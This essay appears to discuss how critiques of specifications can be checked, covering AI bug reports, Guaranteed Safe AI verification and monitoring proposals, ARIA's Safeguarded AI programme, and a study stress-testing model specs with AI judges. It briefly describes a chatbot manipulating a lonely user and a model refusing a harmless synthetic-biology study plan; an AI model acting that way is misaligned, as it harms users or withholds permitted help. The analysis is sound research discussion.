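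The test cases clearly saved checking time. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Anthropic's reports included minimal test cases that let engineers confirm each bug quickly. Mozilla also encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one by hand, an offer few maintainers would make for prose reports. Anthropic submitted 112 reports in total.

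Mozilla's intent claim was also unusually easy to establish. Mozilla rates a bug as serious based on symptoms, such as the program using memory it has already released, without first building an attack. Nobody wants a browser to use released memory, so once a tool detects this, little is left to dispute.

A working example can leave open whether a bug is critical. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that AI-assisted reports to QEMU, a program that emulates computers, now usually include a test case. One report of nearly 4,000 words came with its own test program. It took some reading to find that QEMU shuts down if somebody corrupts the data it receives when a virtual machine moves between hosts. Bennée found the text persuasive but still couldn't tell whether the problem was critical, and thought a specialist would probably have to look at it. Nearly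 half of QEMU's open confidential reports concern neglected parts of the code, where nobody is likely to look at them.

GitHub now requires a working demonstration of harm, but its announcement gives no figures for the requirement's effect. The announcement also describes reports that are technically accurate but concern behavior that isn't a fault, such as code running after a user has chosen to download and trust it. In the scan of curl, the maintainers confirmed five of 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was the finding that had things backwards.

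Requiring a reproducible case can also discard true objections. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page says that an issue nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable and so isn't a security bug. That is a sensible way to limit what maintainers investigate, but a failure to reproduce is itself a null result, and it may only mean that the tester lacked the right hardware or that the bug depends on rare timing. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page is more careful, and tells agents to state explicitly when they couldn't produce a reproducer.

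Even valid reports can be too numerous for people to handle. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" as different people found the same bugs with the same tools. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Whoever does this sorting also decides which findings the maintainers never see.

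Bennée asks reporters to propose a patch, because a patch often makes the issue clearer than the description does. A critic of a specification could likewise attach a new wording. A machine could then list short traces that one wording allows and the other forbids, and the authors would see what the critic wants changed, including any useful behaviour that the new wording would forbid.

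## How far does this carry over to safety specifications for AI systems?

The file rule mentions only approvals and deletions, so a reader can picture any trace it permits. Some researchers want formal specifications for AI systems whose actions have much wider effects, such as those that run a power grid or search for new medicines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name.

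The definition has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain an opaque neural network, because no output reaches the world until it passes verification.

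Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (it encodes everything people might want, in every context). At level 2, an AI system interprets a text in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express. At level 5, an AI system writes the specification and people audit all of its parts. The paper gives little guidance on how to audit a specification. It suggests that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications or generate cases where two candidates differ. PICK now generates such cases for small formal languages.

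### A rule about DNA

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose the rule is that the machine never makes a sequence on a list drawn up by experts. A trace is then a series of orders, and a program can compare each one with the list. If a critic offers an order for a newly discovered virus that isn't on the list yet, then, as with the file rule, the program confirms that the rule permits it, and hardly anyone will dispute that the rule shouldn't.

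The paper also describes a more ambitious rule. The machine should refuse any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another substance harmful to health, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. This rule concerns illness, which happens outside the machine, so a trace has to continue past the order to the shipment, the exposure and the patient. The machine's log covers only the beginning of that trace, and the world model has to supply the rest.

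Let M be the set of runs that the world model allows with the AI in place, R the set of runs that can really happen, and P, as before, the set that the specification permits. The verifier proves that every run in M is also in P. If M contains every run in R, then every run in R is in P too, and the guarantee holds in the real world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation. The model may include impossible runs but must include every possible one.

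A critic who offers a counterexample now makes a third claim, that the run could happen, and no text determines R. Suppose the model treats every protein as infectious unless biologists have ruled that out. M then includes a run in which somebody orders a gene for a harmless research protein and falls ill, so the machine refuses the order. A critic might present the refusal as evidence that the system is too strict. A program can confirm the refusal, but not that the protein is harmless.

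A program could expose a spurious run of the merged traffic light by replaying it on the full design. In the AI case, the full design would include a human body. Dickson (2024) notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. So a biologist has to judge whether the run is possible. Even then, the trace doesn't show whether to refine the world model or loosen the specification, since either change would let the order through.

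The opposite mistake, leaving a real run out of the model, is more dangerous. Suppose a sequence is harmless to human cells but ruins a staple crop, and the model contains no crops. The run is in R but not in M, so the verifier's proof succeeds and a search of the model will never find the problem. As with the file agent that overwrites files, a critic can only describe the problem in prose until somebody adds crops to the model. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but nobody can check that requirement by machine.

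A machine can catch some of these gaps once the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system and switching to a trustworthy backup if the observations don't fit the world model. A log of an event that the model rules out is a checkable counterexample to the model, but for a pathogen this evidence could arrive too late.

### People, probabilities and long traces

The people around the DNA machine are harder to model than the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier cover every case. But if the list includes a laboratory worker who deliberately misuses whatever arrives, many useful sequences lead to harm in some run, and the machine rejects them. If the list leaves that worker out, the guarantee doesn't cover the person the rule was mainly meant to stop. A critic can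 object to the first list with a confirmed trace and to the second with a convincing story.

Using probabilities would avoid some of these refusals, and the definition allows it. The rule might require that an order have at most a one-in-a-million chance of making anyone ill within a year. A single run in which somebody falls ill is then no longer evidence that the order breaks the rule, because the rule allows a few such runs. The critic needs a collection of runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. If the world model gives one route to illness a chance of 0.7 in a million and a separate route 0.4 in a million, the total is 1.1 in a million and the order breaks the rule. A program can add the two numbers, but it has to take them from the world model. If the critic thinks one in a million is too high a limit, no trace will settle whether it is.

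Longer traces are also harder to judge. A trace from an order to an outbreak might include months of deliveries and experiments, most of them irrelevant. A critic can shorten the trace, and a program can check that the rule still permits the shorter version, but the critic may have cut a step that made the events acceptable, such as a patient's consent to a trial.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They give a simple reason to trust short guarantees more. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

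(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

A short period would suit a drone, which can do its damage within minutes. An illness might not appear for weeks, so a rule that covers one day needs a substitute for observed harm, such as "the sequence doesn't resemble a known pathogen". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can track harm well in normal conditions and still fail once an AI system optimises for it. This makes a far-fetched counterexample harder to dismiss. A harmful sequence that passes the resemblance test by a fluke might never come up with a human customer, but an AI system that searches millions of designs for one that passes could find it on the first day.

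### Harm without a definition

The ambitious DNA rule depends on the word "harmful", and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with controversial edge cases. A gene therapy that cures most patients but makes a few worse is one such case. Everyone might agree about what happens in every run and still disagree about whether the machine should make the DNA.

Speech is even more difficult. The paper considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice actually harms someone depends on countless facts about that person, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

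Manipulation raises the same problem. A critic can show a conversation in which a chatbot talks a lonely user out of cancelling a subscription. The transcript is complete, and the reader doesn't need a theory of biology to follow it. But some readers will call it manipulation and others ordinary salesmanship, and no agreed formula separates the two. At level 4 of the paper's scale, a rule otherwise written in logic could use a trained neural network in place of the missing definition. A program could then confirm that the network labels this conversation "not manipulation" and that the rule therefore permits it, but the result would depend on a network that nobody can fully inspect.

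### Can anyone write such a specification?

Dickson doubts that this carries over to the threats that matter most. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms, somebody would have to define misinformation, which is hard because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. The developer also can't know whose mind to model, because a reply might end up in a private email or a political speech. Dickson also argues that a DNA sequence can cause harm in several quite different ways, and that the only precise test of a new virus would be to simulate its effects on a whole body for years.

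In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects more generally that advocates of formal verification in AI safety claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why anyone expects that it would or wouldn't.

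The defenders' best answer is that a specification can rule out harm without defining it, by setting a conservative limit. Ammann gives the example of a model that can't predict a temperature but can establish that it stays below 50 degrees, which is enough if 50 is safe. Another design pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup, and the verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and show that the backup could still bring the system to safety. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus get into a human cell, and acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

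The defenders would rather have a specification that is too strong than one that is too weak. That makes some critiques easier, because a researcher whose gene therapy the machine refuses has a concrete order to show, and a program can confirm the refusal. But the claim that the test errs only on the safe side is a claim about biology. In one of Dickson's examples, somebody uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA. This doesn't require a virus, so Ammann's test for viral entry wouldn't cover it.

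The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. People can already write a list of forbidden DNA sequences without Dickson's whole-body simulation. Ammann, for his part, doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The two sides disagree about the cases in between, such as DNA that resembles nothing on the list, for which the defenders have only sketched a specification.

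Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but moving it can still help. A critic can attack an explicit rule with a trace that anyone can check, whereas objections to a prose threat analysis are mostly prose too. The benefit is smaller if writing the world model takes up time in which somebody would otherwise have thought of the crops.

### What became of the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas in the sources described here, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme's aim, as set out in its original thesis from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifying "gatekeepers".

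ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme had cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work, because Dalrymple now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann is now the director, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

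Both changes move the programme towards specifications that are easier to write and criticise, but ARIA attributes them to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't a judgement on whether anyone can specify harm. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. If a critic claims that a firewall's rules let through a packet they should block, anyone can test the claim by sending the packet to a real firewall.

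Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has turned to software too. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes using neural networks to write verified programs instead of deploying the networks directly, and he is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures measure how often AI can satisfy a given specification, whether or not the specification is correct.

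Ammann acknowledges this in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and therefore calls for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann also asks whose preferences a specification should reflect. The file rule had one owner, who could settle claims about its intent, but a rule about DNA affects patients, researchers and everyone who might catch the disease, and they may disagree about how much risk to accept. Ammann proposes public deliberation and formal bargaining methods for combining their preferences, and lists the problem among the programme's open challenges.

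### Guidelines in ordinary language

Chatbot developers mostly rely on something closer to level 2. They write a long document in ordinary language, called a model specification or a constitution, that describes how the model should behave, and they use it in training. No program can decide what such a text permits, so even the permission claim needs a reader's judgement.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for weak points in AI model specifications. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph without caveats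 telling a company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range of the scores, so the threshold of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models were 3 or more points apart. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models substantially.

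The search is based on the idea that models trained on a clear text should give similar answers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's model specification, then the only detailed one in public. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole document and voted on whether each answer complied. The table counts an answer as a failure if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

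| 1,000 requests from each group | All five models comply (%) | At least one fails (%) | All five fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1 | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| All twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3 | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| The five OpenAI models disagree strongly | 17.9 | 82.1 | 5.1 |

The middle column is unsurprising, because when five answers differ widely, at least one is likely to break a rule. The last column is more informative, because when five very different answers all fail, the text may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts between the instruction to assume users have good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information. But five failures don't prove a contradiction, since a sixth answer might have complied. With a formal specification, a solver could sometimes prove that no answer complies. The requests were designed to be awkward,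 so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into these conflicts.

### When the judges read the rules differently

The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. With flags this common, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42. The judges who voted on formal specifications in *SWE-Proof* reached 0.772, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

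The choice of voting rule therefore makes a large difference. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote and on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. A critic who says that a guideline "permits" or "forbids" an answer is giving one reading of it, and another competent reader may well read it differently.

In one case, a parent who wanted to avoid evolution and climate change asked for a homeschool science curriculum that would still prepare the children for college. The model wrote a detailed outline that left out both topics. Readers can confirm this without trusting the critic, because the transcript contains the request and the answer. The o3 judge found the answer compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude found that it broke the requirement of factual accuracy because it deliberately omitted established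 science. They agreed about what the model had written but disagreed about whether the accuracy requirement covers omissions.

A transcript can also show a fault that isn't in the specification. A user asked for a plan for studying synthetic biology, and Claude 4 Opus refused. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety filter that is especially strict about biology. The transcript proves that the deployed system refused, but rewording the guidelines might not change that. In the formal cases, a critic could test the specification without running any AI system, but here the critic has to work out whether the behaviour came from the document, the training or a filter.

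Zhang and colleagues suggest using the judges' disagreements to find the passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. Examples help, but readers still have to decide which new cases resemble them. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, partly because they call the case directly analogous to an example in OpenAI's document, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. A reader could reply that the essay would have to contain false statements about health, while the business plan needn't.
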